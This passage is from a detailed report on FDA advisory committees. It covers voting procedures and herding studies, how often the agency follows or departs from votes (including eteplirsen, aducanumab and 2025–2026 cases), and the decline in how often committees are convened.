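- members should discuss the issue thoroughly before voting, and the chair should draw out everyone's views, including those of non-voting members
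- questions should have few qualifiers, should not be leading and should avoid double or triple negatives
- staff or the chair should clear up any confusion about a question before the vote, and nobody should discuss its meaning during the vote
- members should vote simultaneously, after which someone should read each name and vote into the record
- members may then explain their votes

The chair may propose their own question but must first check that it fits the announced topic and does not affect the conflict-of-interest screening. The chair or the FDA officer may also reword a confusing question after a vote and hold another vote.

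The guidance rejects secret ballots so that the public can see which expert holds each opinion. *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) also discusses suspicion of collusion between experts and drug companies as a reason for open voting.

At the April meeting, members had about 20 seconds to press a button, and could change their vote until the officer closed the voting. The officer read out the total, and each member then stated their name, their vote and, if they wished, their reason. The system hides votes until everyone has chosen, but Ballman, Kelley and Lipkowitz had already made their doubts clear during the discussion.

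### What the herding studies found

The change in procedure let economists measure herding. *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (Newham and Midjord, 2018) used more than 10,000 votes cast under the two systems to model statistically how members combine their own assessment with the votes they have seen. A later version, *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019), estimated that about half of members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that members actually did so in about 9% of votes cast in turn.

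The second figure is lower because a member who is willing to switch has no reason to when earlier votes are mixed or agree with her own view. The committees in Pham-Kanter's study averaged about 13 votes per question, so 9% would be slightly more than one vote, and a single hidden dissent can make a divided committee look unanimous. The estimate depends on the model because nobody can directly observe a member's private opinion.

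*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study in *Management Science*, examined transcripts and minutes from 563 drug and device meetings between 1999 and 2016. About 45% of questions ended in a unanimous vote when members voted in turn, compared with 26% after the change. The researchers attributed most of the fall to better discussion rather than to the end of herding. Members could no longer hear earlier voters' reasons before voting themselves, so they had more incentive to ask for each other's reasons before the vote. Discussions covered more topics, members directed a larger share of their questions to each other, and speaking time was more even. After the researchers accounted for the range of topics, the direct effect of the voting system fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

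The same study found that drugs that committees recommended after the change were less likely to leave the market over safety or effectiveness or to receive a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent label warning. Committees also recommended a slightly larger share of drugs than before, so they had not simply become stricter.

The improvement in safety after the voting system changed is encouraging, but Congress also tightened the conflict-of-interest rules that year, which affected who sat on the committees. Drugs from the later meetings had also been on sale for less time, so there had been less opportunity for problems to emerge. The fall in unanimous votes is better evidence that the new voting system had an effect than the improvement in safety is.

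*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined heart device panel meetings between 1997 and 2005 in which at least one member dissented. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to be in the minority, both when the panel voted in turn (p = 0.0058) and when it voted simultaneously (p = 0.045). This is the opposite of simple herding, in which later voters would join the majority. But the study excluded unanimous votes, where herding would have been most complete, so the result does not rule it out. The result suggests that speaking order can matter even when members cannot see each other's votes.

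Discussion still seems worth the risk of members influencing each other. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, modelled decisions using meeting transcripts and found that deliberation made the decisions significantly more accurate.

### A unanimous panel and a divided one

When the vaccine committee unanimously backed Moderna's flu vaccine in June 2026, it had the results of a large randomised trial and, for older adults, a comparison of antibody levels. One member called the results "very robust" and another found the data "very convincing" (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*).

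The July votes on compounded peptides were much closer. Narrow majorities recommended letting pharmacies use four of them: KPV and TB-500 for wound healing, BPC-157 for ulcerative colitis, and MOTS-c for weight loss. Fidler (2026) reported in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that the FDA had restricted all four about three years earlier over safety concerns, and that nobody had rigorously tested them for these uses.

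When there is so little evidence, a vote depends heavily on how members think the FDA should treat uncertainty. One member may want proof of safety before pharmacies can sell a substance, while another may think patients should have access unless someone proves harm. But more data does not always produce agreement. The camizestrant panel split despite having a randomised trial with a large effect, because its members disagreed about whether the trial was designed to answer the right question.

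### Voting or only discussing

A vote shows the direction of a committee's advice but not how strongly members hold their views. Gradishar said he was "about as much on the fence as you could get" on camizestrant, but his yes counted as much as Choueiri's. The six members who voted no also differed in their advice. Lipkowitz and Ballman could have changed their minds if the survival results had been better, while Kelley wanted a trial with a different design.

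Singh thought the application needed a committee but would have preferred a "more conceptual discussion" of how to learn more about the drug and the switching strategy. Without a vote, members could have spent more time on what AstraZeneca should do next. Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, has also suggested that votes can be useful but are not needed at every meeting. The agency already holds meetings without votes on subjects such as trial design, which do not suit a yes-or-no answer.

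Committee members strongly favour voting. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* describes interviews in 2024 with 30 current and former members, 87% of whom gave voting the highest score for importance. It also cites a survey by the consulting firm 3D Communications of more than 400 current and former members, 95% of whom wanted to keep votes on the benefits and risks of medical products. However, people who have served on a voting panel may naturally value their vote.

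A better reason to vote is that it limits the FDA's freedom to interpret the discussion. Several members who opposed camizestrant also praised the idea behind it. Without a vote, an official could have quoted that praise and described the committee as broadly supportive. The FDA granted the drug accelerated approval in September 2026 (Wahner, 2026, *FDA Approves Camizestrant Plus a CDK4/6 Inhibitor*), and the 6–3 vote against it shows that the agency departed from the majority's advice.

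The case for voting therefore seems stronger for a decision on a particular product, provided that members explain their votes and the FDA asks about each issue separately. A vote would add little to a meeting about how to design future trials.

### The public record and closed sessions

The FDA streamed and recorded the April meeting. It approved the minutes on 26 May, less than four weeks later, and said a transcript would usually follow ten to twelve weeks after the meeting. The seven-page minutes cover both sessions. They give the vote totals and summarise the reasons on each side, but do not link any vote or reason to a named member. A reader needs the transcript or the recording to learn, for example, that Lipkowitz would have accepted a survival benefit and Kelley would not.

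The FDA can close part of a meeting to protect trade secrets and keep the rest open. A committee could, for example, discuss a confidential manufacturing process in private and then return to open session. Drug meetings are very rarely closed entirely. Daval and colleagues found only two among the 409 they reviewed, though their count probably misses private sessions within otherwise public meetings.

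## How often the FDA departs from the vote, and what followed when it did

Unusually, the FDA approved camizestrant within five months of its committee's 6–3 vote against the drug. Researchers use "concordance" to mean the share of votes on which the agency followed the majority. In three studies of drug committees, concordance ranged from 78% to 88%, depending partly on which votes the researchers counted and how long they waited for the FDA to act.

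### Three counts

Daval and colleagues found 314 meetings at which members voted on a new drug, a new use, a safety action or the withdrawal of an accelerated approval. They excluded five tied votes, three FDA actions they could not classify, and eight votes that a later vote on the same drug had replaced. The FDA followed the majority after 262 of the remaining 298 votes (88%). The rate was nearly the same for new drugs, new uses and safety actions. It was lower for withdrawals of accelerated approvals (75%), but there were only eight such votes.

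Many meetings include several votes. Daval and colleagues counted a whole meeting as favourable if members supported approval for any use. If a committee supported a drug for the sickest patients but opposed it for everyone else, and the FDA approved it for both groups, they would therefore have counted the FDA as agreeing with the committee.

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, found a lower rate of agreement, 78%, for 2008 to 2015. Their sample included 376 of the 404 meetings with votes in those years, according to RAPS. Zhang told BioWorld (2019) that she had often heard a figure above 90%. The FDA was more likely to follow nearly unanimous votes.

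*Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the FDA agreed with its advisory committees after 75 of 88 meetings (85%). The paper counts three tied votes as disagreements. Without them, the rate would be 88%, the same as Daval and colleagues found.

| Study | Years | Meetings | Time allowed for the FDA to act | Agreement |
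|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2008–2015 | 376 | One year | 78% |
| Daval and colleagues | 2010–2021 | 298 | Until November 2022 | 88% |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | 2017–2021 | 88 | One year | 85% |

The periods overlap, so some of the same meetings appear in more than one study.

The FDA's decisions agreed with its advisers' votes 57% of the time in 2025, down from 84% for 2020 to 2024, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies reported by BioSpace. Jefferies counted seven meetings in 2025 and three decisions against the vote. With so few meetings, three or more disagreements would occur by chance about 9% of the time even if the underlying rate of disagreement had stayed at 16%. Jefferies also appears to have counted separate products as separate meetings, because the article describes a single session in May that covered four applications. The 2025 figure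 is a reason to keep watching the rate, but it does not establish that the FDA has changed its attitude to its advisers.

### How waiting longer changes the result

Daval and colleagues checked the FDA's decisions on new drugs twice, one year after each vote and again on 30 November 2022.

| Committee's vote | Matching FDA decision | After one year | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For approval | Approved | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
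| Against approval | Not approved | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Either | Either | 185 of 215 (86%) | 182 of 207 (88%) |

The totals in the last column are smaller because it leaves out the eight votes that later votes had replaced. Overall agreement barely changed because two larger changes offset each other. The FDA eventually approved nearly every drug that a committee had supported, which raised agreement, but it also approved a third of the drugs that committees had opposed, which lowered it.

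The length of follow-up probably also explains why the studies seem to contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was stricter than its committee in 75% of disagreements, while Daval and colleagues found that it was usually more lenient. One year after the votes in Daval and colleagues' sample, the FDA had not approved 22 new drugs that committees supported and had approved eight that they opposed, so it was stricter in 73% of those disagreements, close to Zhang and colleagues' figure. By November 2022, the numbers were five and 20, so it was stricter in only 20%.

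Of those 20 approvals after a negative vote, at least 12 came more than a year after the meeting. By then the sponsor may have finished another trial, proposed a different dose or narrowed the group of patients. In that case, the FDA and the committee would have judged different evidence, and the approval would not mean the agency thought its advisers were wrong.

Committees advised the FDA to wait for trial results before approving two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, and a new use of a third, pembrolizumab. The agency approved selinexor and olaparib before the results were available. It waited for the pembrolizumab results before approving the new use, roughly as the members had advised. A count that compares only the vote with the final decision would treat all three approvals as departures.

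When the FDA approved a drug that a committee had first opposed, it usually did so without another vote, so outsiders cannot tell whether any new evidence would have persuaded the committee. For six such drugs in the sample, the FDA did ask the committee again. The members supported all six at the second meeting, and the agency approved them.

The studies differ more on safety actions. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA departed from 13 safety votes (48%), and in 12 of those cases it did less than the committee wanted. Daval and colleagues found only three departures in 26 votes, and in all three the agency also did less. Label changes can take more than a year to negotiate, which may explain part of the gap. Both samples are also small.

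### Temporary and permanent members

Chaudhry and colleagues compared the FDA's eventual action with the majority vote among temporary members, whom the agency picks for a particular meeting, and among permanent members. The majority of temporary members agreed with the FDA at 77 of the 88 meetings (87.5%), and the majority of permanent members at 71 (80.7%). A difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22), so it is not clear evidence that temporary members are more likely to agree with the agency.

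When temporary members disagreed with the FDA, they favoured putting or keeping the product on the market in nine of 11 cases, compared with ten of 17 for permanent members. Chaudhry and colleagues reported a statistically significant difference in these patterns, but the numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion. On camizestrant, the FDA sided with the permanent members against the temporary ones, so its influence over who votes does not guarantee the result it later wants.

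### Agreement is weak evidence of influence

Some agreement would occur even if the FDA ignored its committees. Of 207 new drugs in Daval and colleagues' final count, committees supported 147 and the FDA approved 162. At those rates, votes and decisions would match about 62% of the time if they were unrelated. The observed 88% is well above that, but the committees and the FDA also see the same trials, and a drug with a large benefit and mild side effects will usually persuade both.

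Daval and colleagues suggest that members may also be good at predicting a decision the agency was already going to make, or that the FDA may organise the meeting to favour the answer it wants. The FDA controls the wording of the question, which would help it do so.

*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies of what influences the agency. Only one, by Lavertu and Weimer in 2011, tried to estimate the effect of committee votes rather than just count how often decisions matched them. They found that approval was more likely and came sooner when a larger share of members voted for a drug. They adjusted for other differences between the applications, but the strength of the evidence affects both the vote and the decision and is hard to adjust for fully.

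Stronger evidence would be cases in which FDA staff wrote down a recommendation before the meeting and changed it because of something the members said. The agency's published files rarely contain enough detail to identify such cases. The files on eteplirsen are unusually detailed, but they describe a case in which the staff and most of the committee agreed and the official in charge overruled them.

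### Eteplirsen

Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about one boy in 3,600. A genetic mutation leaves patients with almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells from the strain of contracting. They gradually lose the ability to walk and usually die between their teens and thirties. Sarepta designed eteplirsen (Exondys 51) to make cells skip a section of the dystrophin gene's instructions and produce a shortened but partly functional protein. About 13% of patients are candidates for the drug.

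Sarepta sought accelerated approval for eteplirsen, with dystrophin as the surrogate endpoint. Its main study had 12 boys, of whom eight received the drug and four received a placebo for 24 weeks, and then all 12 took the drug. A 2013 journal article reported that about half of the boys' muscle fibres contained dystrophin after 48 weeks, and Sarepta promoted the result in a press release.

FDA inspectors visited the laboratory and found serious problems with its methods. Three pathologists then reread the images without knowing which boys had received which treatment. For boys on the lower dose, the share of fibres with dystrophin rose from 18% to 70% in the original analysis, but from 14% to 23% in the new reading.

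In their briefing document for the committee meeting on 25 April 2016, FDA staff explained why even the lower figures overstated the amount of dystrophin. A fibre counted as positive if it contained any dystrophin. If a quarter of the fibres were positive but each had only 3% of the normal amount, the muscle would have less than 1% of normal. A Western blot, which measures the quantity of a protein, showed that dystrophin averaged 0.93% of normal in 11 boys after about three and a half years of treatment.

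Sarepta described the same measurement as an 11.6-fold increase. That calculation depended on a value of 0.08% for untreated boys, which was too low for the test to measure reliably. Most of the untreated samples also came from boys who were not in the study, because the laboratory had used up the original tissue.

Outsiders could check much of this argument. The FDA printed both measurements for each of the 11 boys, including one who had dystrophin in a third of his fibres but only 0.38% of the normal quantity. Outsiders also had longer than usual to study the data, because the agency had released its first briefing document for a January meeting that bad weather postponed. Sarepta used the time to publish a list of "key inaccuracies" in the document, and FDA staff replied in the April version. Duchenne specialists writing from UCLA (2016) later told the agency that they had thoroughly reviewed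 the data in both documents, and complained that the agency was taking too long to decide.

More than 50 people registered to speak at the meeting on eteplirsen. The committee voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval, according to Borio's *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (2016). BioWorld reports the vote as 8 to 5, but adds that one member said he had meant to vote in favour, which would make it 7 to 6. The six supporters included the consumer representative and the two patient representatives. On a separate question, members voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that the clinical results did not provide substantial evidence that the drug worked.

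The FDA's review team also opposed approval, but Janet Woodcock, who headed the drug center, told an internal board that she had leaned towards approval since 2014. At the committee meeting, she argued that regulators worry about approving drugs that don't work but give little thought to the harm of rejecting one that does. On 4 May, before seeing even drafts of the staff's final reviews, she told the team that she intended to approve eteplirsen.

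The FDA then waited for results that the committee never saw. In a different study, Sarepta measured dystrophin before and after 48 weeks of treatment and had usable results from 12 boys. Their average dystrophin level rose by about 0.3% of the normal amount. The increase was statistically significant, but only one boy gained more than 1% of the normal amount.

Woodcock and Ellis Unger, who directed the office that would normally have made the decision, both accepted that eteplirsen increased dystrophin. They disagreed about whether so small an increase was "reasonably likely" to help patients, which is the legal standard for accelerated approval. Woodcock thought that earlier studies were too inconsistent to set a minimum useful level of dystrophin, and that differences between zero and 10% of normal probably mattered. She also counted in the drug's favor that it seemed fairly safe, that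 the disease was fatal, and that patients had no approved treatment. In her view, approval used "the greatest flexibility possible" under the law.

Unger replied that she had to show why 0.3% would help, rather than ask others to prove it wouldn't. A trace of an enzyme can sometimes have a large effect, but dystrophin supports the structure of a muscle cell, so he doubted that a trace of it could do much. He compared the effect to clearing 1/32 of an inch from 10 inches of snow. The boys in the main study had also declined at about the same rate as untreated boys elsewhere. He wanted Sarepta to test much higher doses, which animal studies suggested might work better.

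Unger's argument seems stronger on the evidence available at the time. The minimum useful level was uncertain, which was a reason to doubt that any particular increase was enough, and the small study showed no reliable sign of benefit. But he could not rule out a benefit. The dispute was partly about how much uncertainty parents of boys with a fatal disease should be allowed to accept.

Woodcock also gave the board a financial reason for approval, which no clinical briefing document would contain. She said that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized" and that without approval it could not afford to keep studying eteplirsen and similar drugs.

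Unger appealed. The board, chaired by Luciana Borio, the FDA's acting chief scientist, concluded that Woodcock had considered the relevant evidence and that Unger had been given a fair chance to make his case. But it called Woodcock's early and extensive involvement "troubling", because staff who knew her conclusion had stopped offering substantive criticism. Borio thought the data were inadequate. The board urged Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, to review the science himself or convene a panel of experts to do so.

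Califf deferred to Woodcock, according to RAPS. He found that she had not neglected her responsibilities or given in to outside pressure, BioPharma Dive reported. The FDA approved eteplirsen in September 2016 and required another trial. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* contrasts this decision with the FDA's rejection of an earlier Duchenne drug, which had been tested in three randomised trials with a total of 290 patients.

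The public can read both sides of the dispute because the FDA included the memos in the approval package. The memos are far more candid than a press release would have been. But they exist because Unger, a senior official, appealed Woodcock's decision, and she wrote hers mainly to answer her own staff. If he had not appealed, the committee's members might have learned much less about why she went against their vote.

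Later studies have not settled the question. In a larger trial, 79 boys received eteplirsen for 96 weeks, and their dystrophin reached 0.63% of normal, according to *FDA-approved antisense oligonucleotide therapies for duchenne muscular dystrophy*. Their walking and breathing declined more slowly than those of untreated boys in other studies. But researchers chose that comparison after the trial, because they had decided that the trial's own control group was unsuitable, as those boys had different mutations. Without random assignment, differences in care or disease severity could account for some or all of the apparent benefit.

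Unger had also warned that the decision would lower the standard for other drugs. The FDA has since granted accelerated approval to three more exon-skipping drugs for Duchenne based on increased dystrophin, according to *Microdystrophin Expression as a Surrogate Endpoint for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy Clinical Trials*. The average increases were 0.8%, 0.92% and 5.3% of normal. Unger objected again in the case of golodirsen. Peter Stein, another senior FDA official, granted Sarepta's appeal but criticised the company for failing to carry out eteplirsen's confirmatory trial on time, according to Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*.

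### Aducanumab

In November 2020, the same committee considered aducanumab (Aduhelm), Biogen's antibody for Alzheimer's disease, which clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. Biogen had stopped two large trials of the same design in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. After more data came in, one looked successful. Patients on the high dose declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, high-dose patients did slightly worse than those on placebo. About four in ten high-dose patients had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, most without symptoms.

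Biogen and the FDA wrote a joint briefing document. The agency's clinical staff found the successful trial persuasive and looked for explanations of the failed one, such as differences in dosing. Tristan Massie, an FDA statistician, disagreed in a review included in the same package. He thought that the trials contradicted each other and that the evidence did not support approval. The public version disclosed this disagreement, but a reader who read only the main document would have got a much more favourable impression.

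The FDA asked whether members could reasonably treat the successful trial as the primary evidence that aducanumab worked, given the results of the other studies. Ten said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes.

On 7 June 2021, the FDA approved aducanumab anyway, but for a reason it had not asked the committee about. It granted accelerated approval because the drug reduced amyloid, and it considered that reduction reasonably likely to slow patients' decline. At the meeting, an FDA official had told members that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate for effectiveness.

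That change made the public package much less useful for testing the decision. Readers could see from the amyloid measurements that the drug removed plaques, but they could not know that the approval would depend on whether removing plaques helps patients. Outside experts therefore had no occasion to debate that question before the decision, although it was at least as difficult as the one the FDA had asked. With eteplirsen, the committee considered the right question, but the measurements that decided the approval came later.

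Three members resigned in protest, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues. The first version of the label did not limit use to patients with mild disease, like those in the trials. The FDA added that limit in July 2021.

A congressional inquiry published findings in December 2022 that went well beyond what the briefing package had disclosed. According to Forrest and colleagues, the inquiry criticised an "atypical" process and inappropriate collaboration between the FDA and Biogen. It also found that the agency had carried out a "substantially abbreviated review process" when it changed to accelerated approval.

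Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit. It gave business reasons and did not cite safety or effectiveness. Medicare, which insures most older Americans, had restricted coverage to patients in trials, so sales had been very low. Whether aducanumab slows Alzheimer's disease remains unresolved.

Some later evidence favours the FDA. Two other antibodies that remove amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slowed decline in large randomised trials, and the agency gave both traditional approval. Amyloid was therefore a more reasonable surrogate than many critics thought in 2021. But each antibody binds to amyloid differently, and another drug's success cannot resolve the conflict between aducanumab's own trials. Even if the surrogate was sound, the FDA could have consulted its advisers before relying on it.

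### Zusduri, Blenrep and SI-6603

In the three departures that Jefferies counted in 2025, the FDA approved two cancer drugs after negative votes and rejected a treatment for back problems after a positive one.

Zusduri, from UroGen, is a gel that delivers chemotherapy into the bladder to treat a form of bladder cancer that tends to return. In May 2025, the FDA's cancer committee voted 5 to 4 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks. Tumours disappeared in about 78% of patients within three months, but the main trial had no comparison group. Patients would otherwise have had repeated surgery, and members disagreed about how much a direct comparison with it mattered. The FDA approved Zusduri in June. Outsiders could judge whether the agency was right to accept a trial without a comparison group, because the public documents had described this weakness before the vote. The committee was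 also almost evenly split, so the approval was only a small departure from its opinion.

Blenrep, GSK's drug for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, had stronger evidence of benefit but often damaged patients' eyes. GSK proposed two combinations of Blenrep with other drugs. In July, members voted 5 to 3 against one combination and 7 to 1 against the other, at the doses GSK had proposed. In October, the FDA approved only the combination that had lost 5 to 3, and only for patients who had already tried at least two treatments. GSK had wanted it for patients who had tried one.

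The FDA rejected half of GSK's proposal for Blenrep and approved the rest with restrictions, so the committee may have had considerable influence. A study of how often the FDA follows committee votes would probably still record the decision as an approval after a negative vote. To determine the committee's influence, researchers would need to compare the approved label with each member's objections.

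The FDA was stricter than its advisers on SI-6603, Seikagaku's injection for leg pain caused by a slipped disc. The agency may refuse a drug after a favourable vote because of a manufacturing problem rather than a disagreement about the clinical evidence. Forrest and colleagues report that in an earlier study by McCormack, covering 2010 to 2015, clinical concerns explained most disagreements, but 24% had no known reason. A published complete response letter could supply the missing reason.

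### Should the FDA have to explain a departure?

The law requires the responsible FDA official to review a drug committee's recommendation within 90 days and notify the affected parties of the decision, or of why there is none yet. The official must also document the reasons for the final decision, but does not have to reply publicly to the committee's arguments. A reader may have to work out from a long approval package which of the members' objections the agency rejected and which it thought later evidence had resolved.

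Supporters of a stricter duty to explain can point to aducanumab. If the FDA had needed to publish a direct answer to the ten members who voted no, it would have had to admit that it was relying on a question it had not asked them, and it might have consulted them first. The duty would also help when the FDA has a good reason, such as new evidence or a safer label, because people can't give it credit for that reason unless they know it. Daval and colleagues describe the aducanumab dispute as an example of how overruling advisers without adequate justification damages the FDA's reputation.

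Writing a reply to the committee would add little work, because the FDA departs from only a few votes each year and its officials already write memos explaining their approvals. In two or three pages, the reply could list the committee's main objections, the FDA's answer to each, and any important evidence that arrived after the meeting.

The first argument for leaving the FDA free to depart from the vote is that Congress gave it the decision. Its staff also spend months with the full application, while a committee may discuss it for half an hour. The FDA can ask the sponsor for more data and wait for the answer, as Zhang and colleagues note, while members have to vote on what they have that day. If the agency had to write a special defence of every departure, officials might follow a weak recommendation to avoid trouble. Companies and patient groups could use the defence in lawsuits or campaigns,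 so lawyers might make it so cautious that readers learned very little from it. The agency would also have another reason not to call a committee.

Confidentiality also makes it harder for the FDA to explain why it refused a product, because the reason may involve a manufacturing secret. The agency could still name the general subject and say that the committee had not considered it.

These are good objections to a binding vote or a veto for members, but weaker ones to a short written reply, which would leave the official free to disagree. Pressure to follow bad advice is a real risk, but an official who can explain a decision to the sponsor and to her own staff should usually be able to explain it to the committee. Explanation probably would not prevent every doubtful approval, since Woodcock knew the objections to eteplirsen in detail and approved it anyway. But her explanation let outsiders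 see that the dispute was about whether an increase of 0.3% was enough, and check that judgement against later trials.

The reply would be most useful if the FDA also had to say in it whether it had changed the grounds for approval since the meeting. The agency can easily answer that, but it is very hard for outsiders to find out in time. When the grounds have changed and the decision is not urgent, the FDA could send members the new evidence and publish their written comments, without the expense of a second meeting.

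## The FDA's choice of whether to convene a committee

The FDA now consults advisory committees about new drugs much less often. Of the new drugs it approved in 2011, 59% had first gone before a committee, compared with 6% in 2021. Drugs that did not go before a committee reached the market without a public briefing package.

### What the law requires

Under section 355(s) of title 21 of the U.S. Code (reproduced on GovInfo), the FDA must either refer a new drug to an advisory committee before approving it or summarise its reasons for not doing so in the action letter, which tells the sponsor the decision. The rule applies to a drug if the agency has never approved any of its active moieties, the parts of a molecule that produce its effect, and to a biological product if all its active ingredients are new.

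The FDA can easily satisfy the alternative, which is to explain in a letter why it did not convene a committee. The statute does not say which reasons are good enough, and the letter goes out with the decision, too late for anyone to ask for a meeting. The duty to convene a committee or give reasons applies to approvals of new substances, so it does not cover a new use for an older drug, such as Truqap in prostate cancer. It also does little for a sponsor whose product the FDA refuses.

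When the FDA decides not to convene a committee for a drug with a new active ingredient, it has to explain why. But *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) reports that Joseph Daval, who led two studies of the committees, and his colleagues found that the agency gave only a "broad rationale". Daval was therefore close to right in practice when he said in Endpoints News' *Where did all the FDA adcomms go?* that the fall in meetings was hard to explain because the FDA "doesn't have to explain that decision".

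### Deramiocel, with and without a meeting

The FDA has refused Capricor's cell therapy deramiocel twice, the first time without a committee meeting and the second time after one. In the first refusal, in July 2025, it cited manufacturing deficiencies and insufficient evidence of effectiveness. Nicole Verdun, who ran the FDA office responsible for the product, had scheduled a committee meeting, but her superior Vinay Prasad reportedly cancelled it, according to BioSpace's *Capricor’s regulatory odyssey for DMD cell therapy hits second FDA rejection*. Capricor replied that it had already answered the manufacturing concerns and that the agency had not reviewed its answers. Because there was no meeting, there was no briefing package in which to compare the two accounts.

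In December 2025, Capricor announced that the HOPE-3 trial, in 106 boys and men with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, had met its main endpoint (arm function) and a secondary endpoint (heart function). This time the FDA scheduled a committee meeting, for 29 July 2026, and wrote in its briefing document that HOPE-3 had met neither endpoint.

The FDA and Capricor had analysed the trial under different versions of the statistical analysis plan, which fixes in advance how investigators will treat the data. Capricor has said that the FDA used a draft instead of the version the company meant to be final, according to BioSpace's *Capricor soars on potential FDA review extension, filing amendments*. Committee members called the heart data "very fragile" and voted 9 to 3 against approval. In the full results, later published in *The Lancet*, the heart result across all patients was no longer statistically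 significant. This supports the FDA on the heart endpoint, which the committee spent most of its time on, but does not settle the argument about arm function, which Capricor then made the basis of its application. The FDA refused the therapy again in November.

The committee probably did not change the outcome, since the agency had doubted the evidence all along. But for more than seven months, families and investors had heard mainly from the company about whether the trial had succeeded. Because the FDA convened the committee, they learned that the agency disagreed with the company and why.

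### How far the number has fallen

The figures come from several counts with different rules.

| Count | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Human drug committee meetings | 50 in 2012 | 18 in 2020 and 18 in 2021 |
| Of those, meetings with a vote on initial approval | 26 in 2012 | 8 in 2021 |
| Meetings without a vote on a regulatory action | 14 in 2011 | 1 in 2021 |
| Newly approved drugs that had been before a committee | 55% in 2010, 59% in 2011 | 8% in 2020, 6% in 2021 |
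| Meetings counted by Jefferies | Average of 12 a year, 2021 to 2024 | 7 in 2025 |

The first three rows come from Daval and colleagues. Meetings had been frequent for at least a decade before their peak year. McKinsey's *FDA advisory committee outcomes* counted 543 for drugs from 2001 to 2010, or about 54 a year. The 18 meetings in 2021 include a single gathering on cancer indications that Daval and colleagues counted as six, so committees assembled fewer than 18 times that year.

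The percentages come from an earlier study by Daval's group in *Health Affairs* (2022), which covered 482 new drugs and biological products. Committees had reviewed 114 of them (24%) before approval. News accounts of the study give different starting figures for the decline because they start in different years. Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees* starts from 55% in 2010, and Craven starts from 59% in 2011. Carome (2022), in *Outrage of the Month*, gives both figures.

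The study counted only drugs that the FDA approved, so the percentages may exaggerate the decline. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Advisory Committees As The Court Of Appeals* says that by 2022, committees served mainly as a last chance for companies to prevent or overturn a rejection. If the agency mostly calls meetings on drugs it is inclined to reject, a count of approved drugs will miss many of them. But the number of meetings also fell by almost two-thirds, so both measures show a decline.

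The record is patchier after 2021. Meetings on new drug applications recovered slightly in 2022, according to Pink Sheet's *Will US FDA Advisory Committees Rebound In 2023?*. The Jefferies figures reported by BioSpace cannot simply extend the earlier series, because Jefferies counted five meetings in 2020 and Daval and colleagues counted 18. Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook* reports that the FDA's online calendar omitted many meetings held between 2020 and 2023, so its researchers had to check each committee's page.

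Daval and colleagues suggest several reasons for the long decline. The FDA may have become more selective, found the preparation too expensive, or come to rely more on its own reviewers. They doubt that the pandemic explains much, since the agency could hold meetings online. Daval told Endpoints News that the FDA may also avoid a committee when it wants to approve a drug and fears a negative vote. The available figures don't show which of these explanations are correct. Committees had backed 104 of the 114 approved drugs they reviewed, but those results don't show how they would have voted on the 368 they never reviewed.

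### Nine months without a drug meeting

In July 2025, a committee voted 10 to 1 that Otsuka and Lundbeck had not shown that Rexulti, an antipsychotic, worked for post-traumatic stress disorder. The FDA did not convene another committee on a drug until the camizestrant and Truqap meeting of 30 April 2026. Its vaccine advisers met in October 2025 and March 2026, but only to choose the strains for coming seasons' vaccines, according to McKenzie.

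George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center, said in September that the agency "would like to get away" from having panels examine and vote on individual drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. He then disputed the report. The health department, which oversees the FDA, said committees would remain "a critical tool" and that the agency would decide case by case whether to convene one, according to BioSpace's *FDA Flip-Flops on Scrapping Adcomms*.

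Jefferies attributed the empty calendar largely to a September decision to phase out meetings on individual applications. The department's statement contradicts that, and Tidmarsh resigned in early November, five months or more before meetings resumed. Consultants who spoke to McKenzie's outlet offered more mundane causes that may matter as much. Five people had led the drug center in 16 months. The agency was short of staff, and tighter limits on industry ties may have made experts harder to find. Meetings take months to plan, so an office in turmoil can easily drop them.

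No official total for 2026 has appeared, but press reports and FDA documents establish a minimum.

| Date in 2026 | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March | Vaccine strains for the coming season | Discussion of strain selection |
| 30 April | Camizestrant for breast cancer | 6–3 against |
| 30 April | Truqap for prostate cancer | 7–1 in favour, one abstention |
| 18 June | Moderna's flu vaccine | 9–0 in favour |
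| July | Peptides for compounding pharmacies | Narrow majorities for four |
| 29 July | Deramiocel for Duchenne heart disease | 9–3 against |

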